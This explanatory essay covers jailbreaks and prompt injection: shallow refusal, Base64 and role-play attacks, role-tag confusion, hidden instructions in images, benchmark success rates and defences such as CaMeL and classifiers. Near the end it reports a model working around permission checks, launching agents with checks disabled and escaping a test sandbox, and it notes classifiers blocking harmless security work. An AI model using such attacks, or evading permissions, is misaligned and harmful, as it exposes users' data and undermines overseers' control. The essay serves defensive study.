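A developer might train a model to have several directions that each support refusal, so that a jailbreak suppressing one would leave the others working. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this approach on Llama 3 8B and other models, and its training produced multiple such directions.

These internal experiments show that someone with access to a model's workings can control refusal, which matters for models that anyone can download. But the user of an ordinary chatbot can only type, and except for the test with one suffix, the experiments by Arditi and colleagues and by Ratnakar and Vats don't show which prompts produce the same internal change.

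### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model seems to have an extra chance to notice a harmful request before it answers. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) tested this on four open reasoning models with about 8 to 20 billion parameters, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones.

A simple classifier, trained on the model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning, predicted whether the model would eventually refuse. With refusals and answers weighted equally, it was right 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first token itself was almost useless for prediction. The internal signal appeared mostly as the model finished reading the prompt.

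Many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, so an early prediction does not prove that the reasoning was useless. To test this, the researchers let the models reason for a while, then generated several endings from the same point. After 20% of the reasoning, the endings nearly always led to the same decision. The researchers also compared each model with its reasoning switched on and off, and the decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where it changed, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more willing to answer in general, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse.

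The written reasoning can suggest otherwise. In 15% to 34% of the samples, it switched at least once between leaning towards an answer and leaning towards refusal. Most of these switches (71% to 92%) had no measurable effect on the outcome. The rest usually moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so real deliberation does happen, but rarely.

Ri and colleagues then tried nine existing defences, some of which add safety reminders to the reasoning while others retrain the model. None reduced both kinds of error on any of the four models. ThinkSafe, for example, lowered the share of harmful prompts that Qwen3-8B answered from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised the share of harmless ones it refused from 6.0% to 44.6%. The team chose difficult prompts, so these rates overstate the errors in everyday use, but the trade-off is still serious.

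These results fit an explanation based on internal directions better than one based on a few protected opening words. The decision could be read from the model's internal state before it had written anything, while the first word revealed little about it. Supplying a different opening might still change the outcome, but the study did not test such harmful openings.

In some models, the decision seems to change at the end of the reasoning instead. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that an internal refusal score dropped sharply in poorly aligned reasoning models over the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no drop. Ri and colleagues tested two models from those families, so the studies don't necessarily conflict.

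All of this evidence comes from open models much smaller than the flagship systems of autumn 2026. Larger models might make better use of their reasoning, but reasoning alone didn't protect OpenAI's o1, an early commercial system, from jailbreaks that used random capitalization.

### Which cases the explanations fit

The suffixes behind the press reports on run-on sentences fit these explanations best. Li and Liu found that alignment training makes refusal tokens more likely than affirmative ones at the start of an answer, and their suffixes work by closing that gap. Qi and colleagues describe something similar, and the suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied suggests what may happen inside the model.

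If a refusal depends on the first few tokens of the response, repeated sampling will eventually produce a different opening, which may partly explain why random capitalization works. But Hughes and colleagues got far more successes with scrambled requests than with the same number of unchanged ones, so the scrambling itself must also help, perhaps because refusal training included few examples of such text.

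The training data that ChatGPT recited had also been suppressed without being removed, but refusal had little to do with it. A stronger refusal direction might not have helped, because the model wouldn't classify a request to repeat a word as harmful.

None of the three explanations covers the agent that e-mailed a calendar because of an instruction in a picture. Sending calendar entries is a normal task that the assistant should do when its owner asks, so training had not suppressed it. Qi and colleagues' extra training would probably have left the calendar just as exposed, because it teaches a model to abandon harmful answers, and e-mailing someone's appointments is harmful only if the wrong person asked for it.

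## Why training misses unusual forms and obeys text found in data

Refusal training uses far less text than the training that teaches a language model to read. The model can therefore understand requests in forms that its refusal training never included, which helps explain why disguised requests work. The stolen calendar entries have a different cause. Gemini was wrong about whose instructions it was following because of how a prompt combines instructions and data.

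### Mismatched generalisation and competing objectives

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) uses the term "mismatched generalisation" for the gap between what a model can read and what it has learned to refuse. A large model picks up skills nobody set out to teach it, such as reading Base64, during pretraining on huge and varied text. Refusal training uses a much smaller collection, which probably contains few or no harmful requests in Base64. The model may then follow harmful instructions in Base64 that it would refuse in ordinary text.

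They distinguished this from competing objectives, where a prompt brings the aims of training into conflict. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. For example, a user may ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. The instruction is harmless in itself, but text that begins enthusiastically rarely turns into a refusal. The shallow refusals that Qi and colleagues studied make this conflict easy to exploit.

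Adding refusals of requests written in Base64 to the training data should reduce the mismatch for Base64. But competing objectives could remain even if the training covered every form of writing, because the developer would still reward the model for aims that can conflict.

Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. They read the replies themselves and counted an attack as successful if the reply addressed the request, even inaccurately. Asking GPT-4 for an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests, compared with 6% when the opening was only "Hello!". Forbidding common refusal phrases succeeded on 25%, and reversing those rules lowered the rate to zero. The particular instructions evidently mattered, as the theory of competing objectives predicts.

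For Base64, they encoded the request, the answer or both:

| Version | GPT-4 complied | Claude v1.3 complied | GPT-3.5 Turbo complied | GPT-3.5 Turbo's reply was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Request encoded | 9% | 0% | 0% | 47% |
| Answer encoded | 6% | 3% | 0% | 91% |
| Both encoded | 34% | 38% | 3% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here mainly because it couldn't handle the encoding. But the unusual input explains less of the effect than the theory suggests. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 complied with about three of the 32 requests, compared with one in plain text. Most of the successes also needed an encoded answer, which changes the opening words that a refusal depends on. The best-known example of mismatched generalisation therefore probably works partly because of shallow refusal.

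### Whether greater capability widens the gap

Wei and colleagues predicted that larger models would understand more kinds of disguise and that refusal training might not keep up. Their results for ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, show how this could happen. GPT-4 gave unclear replies to about 20 of 32 requests, refused seven and complied with five. If a better model understood all 32 but still complied with five out of every 12, it would comply with about 13.

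Better training could prevent this by teaching the new model to refuse more of the harmful requests it understands. Models may therefore become more vulnerable to a disguise as they learn to read it, then less vulnerable as they learn to refuse harmful requests that use it. The small ASCII art tests from 2025 weakly support this pattern. Among the models that could read the drawn words, GPT-4.1 complied, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly refused.

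Other comparisons show no simple trend with model size. Li and Liu's suffixes worked far less often on the largest Qwen model than on the smallest. In Wei and colleagues' tests, the most successful role-play attack worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 75% of those to GPT-4. Greater capability can make a model vulnerable to some new attacks, even as better training protects it from others.

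Misspellings and random capitals are plausible cases of mismatched generalisation, since refusal training presumably contains few heavily scrambled requests. But scrambled requests that had worked once often failed when Hughes and colleagues sent them again. Mismatch alone should produce more consistent success, so chance matters too.

*From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both mechanisms to models that accept pictures. However, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with typed harmful requests more often than with pictures of the same requests. One might expect the opposite, since training consisted mostly of text, but perhaps the models complied less with pictures only because they couldn't read some of them.

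If the theory is right, refusals should also be weaker in rare languages, where a model may understand a request but have been trained on few refusals. CSO Online reported that roughly 90% of models are trained in English, and that contextual cues are lost in other languages. This makes the prediction plausible but doesn't test it. A proper test would compare responses to the same requests across languages, and check that the model understood the requests and gave useful answers.

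*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests the theory by combining attacks that a model might resist separately but not together. Wei and colleagues had already found such combinations very effective. Their best one succeeded on 94% of 32 requests to GPT-4, and on 93% of another 317 that they hadn't seen while designing it. But that attack exploited competing objectives as well as unusual forms, so its success doesn't show how much each contributed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the two mechanisms as a prominent hypothesis, and proposed refining it by examining which domains of language a model's training covers.

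The early results show the limits of training against known attacks. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack in the study, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to. But for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a filter that can't decode Base64 won't recognise a harmful request written in it.

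### Why a prompt has no enforced boundary

Prompt injection can succeed even when the instruction is in plain English and asks for something ordinary. *Agentic AI and Security* explains that the model works on a single growing document, even though a chat feels like an exchange between separate speakers.

Early users of language models wrote labels such as "User" and "Assistant" into their prompts by hand. Without them, a model given "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" instead of answering. Developers later replaced the labels with role tags, which software inserts to mark the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's reasoning and tool output.

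Role tags are tokens in the same sequence as the text they label. Training teaches the model to obey text tagged as the user's and to treat a web page as information, but this is a learned convention. Unlike an operating system, which can refuse to run a file regardless of its contents, a model has to work out from its input how much authority each passage should have, and an attacker can write part of that input.

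David C contrasts this with databases. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a field meant for data, such as a name. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation, because it only predicts the next token from everything before it.

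In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) point out that a standard model first converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that doesn't depend on who wrote the token. The word "send" therefore starts with the same embedding in the owner's request and in a stranger's e-mail. Attention then mixes information from both sources in the weighted sums that determine what the model does.

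### Measuring instruction-data separation

In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) measured this separation by placing a harmless extra question, called a probe, either among the instructions or in the data the model was supposed to process. In one example, the model had to judge the sentiment of a text about a failed product launch, and the probe asked what a group of crows is called. If the word "murder" appeared in the output, the model had almost certainly answered the probe.

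A model that separates instructions from data should answer the probe only when it is among the instructions. The separation score is

separation = (probes answered as instructions but not as data) / (probes answered as instructions).

The denominator leaves out probes that the model couldn't or wouldn't answer anyway. A second score, utility, is the share of all probes that the model answers when they are given as instructions. The test collection, SEP, has 9,160 items covering 30 kinds of task.

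None of the nine models separated instructions from data reliably. Without special measures, their scores ranged from 13.3% to 73.2%. The researchers then tried prompts that explained which part was data, and fine-tuned the open models. These are the results for five of the nine:

| Model | Separation, no measures | Separation, best prompt | Separation, fine-tuned | Utility, no measures | Utility, fine-tuned |
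|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% | 95.3% | Not tested | 83.3% | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% | 89.5% | Not tested | 79.2% | Not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% | 49.8% | 98.4% | 86.0% | 51.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% | 62.6% | 93.3% | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% | 92.4% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 30.1% |

Fine-tuning made Llama 2 much less likely to obey embedded questions, which nearly solved the problem as measured, but it also made the model much less likely to answer them when it should. A better prompt greatly improved GPT-4's score without reducing its utility. At 95.3%, GPT-4 still answered roughly 400 probes it should have treated as data. It had also helped to generate the test collection, which may have given it an advantage.

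Within the GPT, Gemma and Llama families, the older or smaller model was better at separating instructions from data. Zverev and colleagues suspect that more capable models can both do the assigned task and answer the probe, while weaker ones can do only the task. Greater capability may therefore widen this gap too, unless developers train against it.

A low score doesn't measure how often real attacks succeed, because the probes were harmless and the researchers put the data in the user's message, which models learn to obey. A person might also answer a question about crows at the end of a document, but wouldn't follow an instruction there to e-mail someone's tax return.

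### How models infer who is speaking

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined why role tags fail to separate text from different sources. The researchers put the same passages of web text inside each of five role tags, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical across tags, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

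The researchers then applied the probe to a conversation about gardening. For the passages in which the model had reasoned about its answer, the probe gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% without any tags and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as the user's. The style of the text affected the model's internal activity in the same way as the tags did, and had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

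The same happened with the kind of mislabelling that matters for agents, when researchers tagged text written in a user's style as tool output. In four open models, the text still looked 76% to 88% like user text internally. Shaib and colleagues similarly found that a syntactic template can lead a model to infer a subject.

Ye and colleagues tested this with data theft by giving an agent a web page to summarise and access to a file of secrets. In 1,000 attempts, the page contained the same command to send out the file, but the surrounding text varied. The agent sent out the file in 2% of the attempts where the command was least like user text by the probe's measure, and in 70% of those where it was most like user text.

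In another test, the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning to justify a harmful request. Rewriting the text in a different style while keeping its argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%. This is better evidence that the apparent speaker affects success than the agent test, where some wordings could have worked better for other reasons. But the internal measurements come from four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may represent roles more reliably.

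Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by memorizing what attacks look like. A model that has learned to treat requests to upload secret files as attacks may refuse them from its owner as well as from a stranger. If it could reliably identify the source of a request, it could treat the two differently.

### Instructions in pictures

A typical vision-language model converts a picture into lists of numbers and processes them together with the prompt text. Words in a photograph can therefore influence the answer much as typed words do, even if no program has extracted them first. Some products also extract text from images and add it to the prompt, as Perplexity's Comet did with faint text in screenshots.

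Role tags are less useful for pictures because the user often supplies the picture. In Trail of Bits' demonstration, the user uploaded the attacker's image, so a model that correctly identified her as the sender could still treat the text in it as her instructions. Distrusting all text in pictures would prevent that mistake, but it would also fail a user who photographs a to-do list and asks the assistant to carry it out. The model has to infer from the user's request whether the picture contains instructions or only information.

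### The dispute over removing prompt injection

David C writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) also calls a full solution unlikely. *SoK* (2026), a survey of these attacks, reports broad agreement in the field that they can be contained but not solved in practice.

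Pant and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for this view. Suppose a program has to guess from a model's internal state whether a piece of text is trusted, and both kinds are equally common. The lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of internal states and 1 if the distributions don't overlap at all. With a TV of 0.9, even the best program would be wrong 5% of the time.

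For the internal states that control a model's actions, however, the proof assumes that the distributions overlap. This is plausible for current models, but better training might make the overlap very small. The main theorem's security property also doesn't fit this problem well. It requires that a change in encoding, such as from plain text to Base64, never change the model's decisions about things like refusals and tools. An agent that obeyed every e-mail from a stranger, whatever its encoding, would meet this requirement. The theorem is therefore more relevant to disguised inputs than to plainly worded injections.

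*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) gives a different proof, about programs that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. In a simple example, prompts lie on a line from 0 to 10, and those below 5 are safe. If a program leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and a small change to a prompt never makes its rewrite jump suddenly, then the program must also leave the prompt at exactly 5 unchanged. The proof extends this to more complicated spaces. But it doesn't cover filters that can reject prompts, and a prompt exactly on the boundary may do little harm.

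The practical evidence is more persuasive than either proof. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. The 41 scenarios included agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through screenshots. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply.

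Attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The number of successes rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the participants hadn't run out of attacks that worked. They had advantages over most real attackers, since they could see the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

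These results also support the view that training helps. Attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable one, and general capability was only weakly related to resistance. For some combinations of model and scenario, every attempt failed. But if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would need only about 140 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and what the agent can do.

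OpenAI expects to keep reducing the risk by training its models against new attacks. It built an automated attacker that tries an injection on a simulated agent and uses the agent's response to improve the attack. In one test, a planted e-mail made the agent send the user's resignation to her chief executive when she had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained Atlas's browser agent against the attacks it had found and released the new version to all users. OpenAI doesn't give the attacks' success rates before and after this training, so outsiders can't judge how much it helped.

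Changing the model's architecture might help more. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gives every token two possible embeddings, one for instructions and one for data. The data embedding is the instruction embedding rotated by 90 degrees. The application decides which one the model uses, so an attacker can't change that choice by writing something in an e-mail.

Across six open models, the new design raised separation scores by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over ordinary models that marked data with special tokens, with little loss of utility. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of injection tests and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. The researchers had not trained the models against attacks, so the improvement came from the design.

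ASIDE also shows that labelling text correctly isn't enough, because a model may not reliably use the labels. With ASIDE, a classifier could perfectly distinguish instructions from data as early as the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B, but 41.3% of the attacks in one test still succeeded, compared with 43.3% without ASIDE. The experiments covered only single exchanges with small models, where the application knew in advance which text was data. Combining ASIDE with training against attacks might work better.

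OpenAI calls a full solution to prompt injection unlikely but expects the risk to fall, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much risk is tolerable. OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which people live with. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects that this comparison shifts responsibility to users, who can learn to recognise a scam but can't repair a model. It argues that using agents for banking or confidential documents is hard to justify until the flaw is fixed.

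### Whether security came too late

In CSO Online's article, David Shipley of Beauceron Security calls security in many AI systems a "bolt-on afterthought". This is largely fair as a criticism of product design. Researchers had published defences against image-scaling attacks five years before Trail of Bits demonstrated such an attack on Gemini CLI. Gemini CLI also ran without a sandbox by default, and its command check missed a second command on the same line. Google could have avoided these weaknesses without any advance in training.

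David C sees SQL injection as a precedent for prompt injection. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. He warns that companies may repeat this pattern by adding language models to most applications before designing them to handle prompt injection.

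Working on security earlier wouldn't have been enough by itself. OpenAI says it began strengthening Atlas's defences long before launch, but it still found a new class of attacks afterwards. Early planning can limit what a deceived agent can do, even if it can't prevent every deception.

Applied to training, "too late" can mean that developers add refusals after pretraining. Wei and colleagues suggest that resolving competing objectives may require teaching human values from the start of pretraining. Shipley would prefer to clean up the training data, but he considers that impossible in practice. Cleaning might remove some dangerous knowledge and private details, but an agent trained on perfectly clean data would still have to decide whether an instruction in an e-mail came from its owner.

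## Defences that do not depend on recognising the disguise

A defence against one disguise often fails against another. Removing invisible characters leaves misspellings in place, a filter that looks for gibberish misses fluent sentences, and ScaleGuard checks only images. Developers can also use defences that don't require them to predict how an attacker will hide an instruction. They can train a model to rank instructions by their source, check its answers and actions, or limit what a deceived agent can do. Some of these defences still depend on a model's judgement.

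Suppose a user gives her assistant a picture of a conference programme and asks which talks clash with her appointments. The assistant can read her calendar and send e-mail. The picture contains an instruction to send her calendar entries to a stranger. The instruction might be faint, visible only after downscaling, or in plain view.

### Ranking instructions by their source

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) argued that models often gave a developer's standing instructions no more priority than text from users or strangers. They ranked the sources of instructions, then generated training examples that taught models to ignore lower-ranked instructions when they conflict with higher-ranked ones. They reported that this made models much more robust, even against kinds of attack missing from the training, and hardly reduced their general abilities.

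Providers now deliberately train models to give more influence to text that carries a privileged label, according to *When Context Gets Root* (2026). Ordinary training conversations reinforce the habit, because models in them almost always follow the developer's instructions. This training makes correct labels more important, since text that is wrongly given a privileged label also gains influence. The ChatInject attack, for example, forges role markers inside a tool's output so that the output appears to come from a more trusted source.

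In the calendar case, source labels may not help, because the user uploaded the picture herself. The hidden request also doesn't conflict with her question, so a model that had only learned to resolve conflicts could answer the question and send the e-mail too. The model needs to learn not to follow instructions in a picture unless the user asks it to.

A newer training method, PIPETTE, teaches something close to this. Before each action, the agent checks whether the action serves what the user asked for. E-mailing a stranger doesn't help find clashing talks, however the picture phrases the request. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that standard attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts against two small PIPETTE-trained models on AgentDojo, a public collection of everyday agent tasks. One of them, Qwen3-4B, also completed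 slightly more tasks without attacks than it had before the training (64.95%, up from 61.86%).

The researchers then chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had worked against the untrained Qwen model and let attackers rewrite their injections about 250 times. The attackers succeeded on up to 10% of the tasks. A published defence usually holds up much less well against attacks adapted to it than its first evaluation suggested.

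Training on more attacks doesn't necessarily help. The same team used two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger collection did worse against unfamiliar attacks. In the worst case, unfamiliar attacks succeeded against it on 19 of the 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller collection. The larger collection gave worse protection in three of the four set-ups.

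The researchers think the tools kept reusing a few tricks in new wording. Both tools had checks to encourage variety, but one tool could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. A developer can therefore collect thousands of differently formatted attacks and still teach the model very little about prompt injection. The tests were small, though, and the 40 tasks were known weak points.

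### Classifiers that read the answer

Someone attempting a jailbreak can scramble a request as long as the model can still decode it, but usually wants a readable answer. A classifier that checks the answer can therefore catch harmful instructions even if it couldn't decode the request.

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers check prompts and answers against written rules about which content is allowed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports strong results on jailbreaks that were not used in training, including some that used entirely new strategies or targeted systems with classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. They increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%.

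*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a version that needs less computing. A small probe scores every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only those that score above a threshold. This adds about 40 times less computing than having one classifier check every exchange in full. Testers also found serious weaknesses about 43% less often, though such discoveries are rare enough that chance may explain some of the difference. The system refused 0.05% of real requests, some of which were presumably harmful. The paper reports 3.5% extra computing, but measures it relative to the previous generation of the system, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier 23.7%.

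Even if filters block few harmless requests on average, they can be a nuisance for biologists and security engineers, who trigger filters for dangerous biology or hacking far more often than someone planning a holiday. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 acknowledges that the cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless work because the company chose a wide safety margin. In early testing, the next version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If the new safeguards are just as robust, as Anthropic says, many of the earlier blocks were probably unnecessary. A less capable model answers the blocked cybersecurity and biology requests, so these users may still get useful help.

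A classifier that checks the model's answers can miss sensitive data if the user asks for an encoded answer, as in most of the successful Base64 attacks. The classifier then has to decode the answer too.

Like deeper refusal training, a classifier for dangerous content does little to protect calendar data, because an entry such as "Dentist, Tuesday, 3 p.m." contains nothing about weapons or hacking. Software can recognise a credit card number by its format, but an appointment looks the same whether the assistant sends it to the user's husband or to a thief. To distinguish the two cases, a classifier needs information about who will receive the data and what the user asked for. It must also check what the agent passes to its tools, since checking only the on-screen answer would miss data sent by e-mail.

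In many products, Anthropic uses probes to inspect what tools return and flag text that resembles an injected instruction. Auto mode, now the default in Claude Code, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls. In the calendar case, the classifier might stop the e-mail even if the assistant had already decided to send it. The probes might flag the hidden text if a tool had fetched the picture, though perhaps not if the user had uploaded it.

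Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If each layer missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, only 1% would get past both. But if both layers tend to miss the same attacks, the share could be close to 10%.

Blocking an attack can also ruin the user's task. PromptGuard, a detection tool, discards any document it flags. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, it stopped slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the tasks. In the calendar case, discarding the picture would protect the appointments but leave the user without her list of clashing talks.

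### Injection rates in 2026

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, give an idea of how well training and classifiers work together. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat later did the same for Opus 4.8:

| Model and task | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer (February 2026) | 1 | 17.8% | – |
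| Opus 4.6 operating a computer (February 2026) | Up to 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 using a browser (May 2026) | Average per attempt | 31.5% | 0.5% |

These figures are for models that reason before acting. The safeguards helped far more in the browser test than in the computer test, but the two tests used different attacks, tasks and numbers of attempts. In a restricted programming environment, Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts without any safeguards.

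A later model can look worse because the test became harder. Anthropic had earlier measured a success rate for browser attacks on Opus 4.5 of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the latest ones, giving the attacker 100 attempts per environment. These results don't establish that Opus 4.5 was safer than Opus 4.8. Even a rate of about 1% represents "meaningful risk", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

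The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, by July 2026, none of the browser attacks in Anthropic's 129 test scenarios succeeded against Claude Opus 5. The headline goes too far, because attackers may find techniques that the scenarios don't include.

Developers are easier to compare on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, which tests whether an injection can make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as sending out private data. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

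A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. As with random capitals, repeated attempts succeeded less often than they would if they were independent, in which case 15 attempts would have about a 38% chance of at least one success.

OpenAI's own tests rank its models differently. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that instructions hidden in outside material succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, all versions of GPT-5.6. Luna was the safest of the three by this measure but the weakest in Gray Swan's test, where attacks on it succeeded 43.9% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra. A company choosing between them would need to know which test is more like its own product.

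Later models seem to have improved further. Anthropic calls Fable 5.1, released in September, its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark. It ran the test without the additional safeguards it uses in production, although an older model could take over when a classifier blocked a request. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a figure from OpenAI's October update that implies a failure rate of about 2.9% for injections in outside material. OpenAI describes the larger GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies released newer models in November.

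The progress isn't universal. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists results from Gray Swan's newer Frontier Hazard Tracker, in which injected instructions succeeded 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

None of these rates is the probability that a particular user will lose data. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send one e-mail to a thousand inboxes. If one in 200 different e-mails succeeds against a model, the average success rate is 0.5%, but that one e-mail may succeed against the same model in most of the thousand inboxes.

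### Keeping untrusted data out of the plan

A developer can also assume that some injections will succeed and design the agent so that those injections can't determine its actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by dividing the work between two models.

The planning model receives the user's request but not the picture. It writes a short program that sets out every step in advance. For the conference, the program might extract the talks from the picture, fetch the user's appointments for those days, compare the times and display the clashes. A separate, quarantined model reads the picture but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and calls the tools.

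The text in the picture may still fool the quarantined model, which could then return the stranger's address instead of the time of a talk. But the program contains no step for sending e-mail, and the picture can't add one. This is true whether the attacker wrote the instruction in plain English, pale blue letters or Base64. The user might get a wrong answer about her talks, but the program won't send her appointments to the stranger.

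The division isn't enough if the task requires sending something. Suppose the user also asks the assistant to e-mail her free times to the organiser at the address on the programme. The plan then includes an e-mail, and an attacker who made the picture can choose where it goes.

CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that every value carries a record of its source and permitted readers. Before a tool runs, a policy written in ordinary code checks the requested action against these records and allows or denies the action. Here, the address came from an untrusted picture and isn't among the calendar's permitted readers, so the policy can deny the e-mail.

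The real organiser's address would also have come from the picture, so a strict policy would block that e-mail too. A looser policy would need another way to confirm that the address is genuine, such as asking the user.

In AgentDojo tests, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections, and agents completed about as many tasks with it as without it, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The paper also reports that CaMeL was much more secure than limiting the available tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's instructions after that text.

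However, CaMeL can't carry out a photographed to-do list, because its planner can't read the picture. Developers also have to write the policies, and any route they overlook can still leak data. A policy that controls e-mail but lets the assistant display web images could leak data through those images, the route EchoLeak used. Microsoft has developed a related system, FIDES, which also controls where information may flow, according to PYMNTS.

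### Narrow permissions and confirmation

Many products could protect the calendar with a simpler design. An assistant that only compares times doesn't need an e-mail tool, and if the application doesn't provide one for this task, the instruction hidden in the picture fails even if the model tries to follow it. If the assistant needs to write to the organiser, the application could give it only the hours when the user is free, without the names of her doctor or clients.

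Narrow permissions make an assistant less convenient. If a user asks it to find a calendar clash and then wants it to tell a colleague, the user has to grant another permission. Developers may prefer to grant all permissions at the start, as in the Zapier set-up that Trail of Bits used.

Permissions are most reliable when software outside the model enforces them. Anthropic's monitoring found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, worked around broken permission checks while trying to finish the user's task. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

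Anthropic also tested Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. The test was designed to elicit this behaviour, so it should be far rarer in normal use, but keeping passwords out of an agent's reach prevents the agent from misusing them at all.

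Asking the user to confirm an action is useful when she sometimes wants it and sometimes doesn't. Before the assistant sends anything, the application could show her the recipient's address and the exact appointments, and she would probably notice that she never asked to write to this person.

Asking the user for approval works badly when the requests become routine. If an agent asks 50 times a day and the user reads one request in ten, she has only a 10% chance of reading the single malicious one, unless it catches her eye. Tracebit's attack exploited the blanket approvals that people give to avoid being asked. Auto mode can reduce the interruptions by letting a classifier judge the actions, but the user is then exposed to the classifier's mistakes instead of her own.

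A careful user also needs to see what she is approving. Tracebit's padded command and Rehberger's link both hid the part she would have needed to see. An application should show the complete action, with invisible characters removed or marked, and should write the description itself, because an attacker may be able to influence a summary written by the model.

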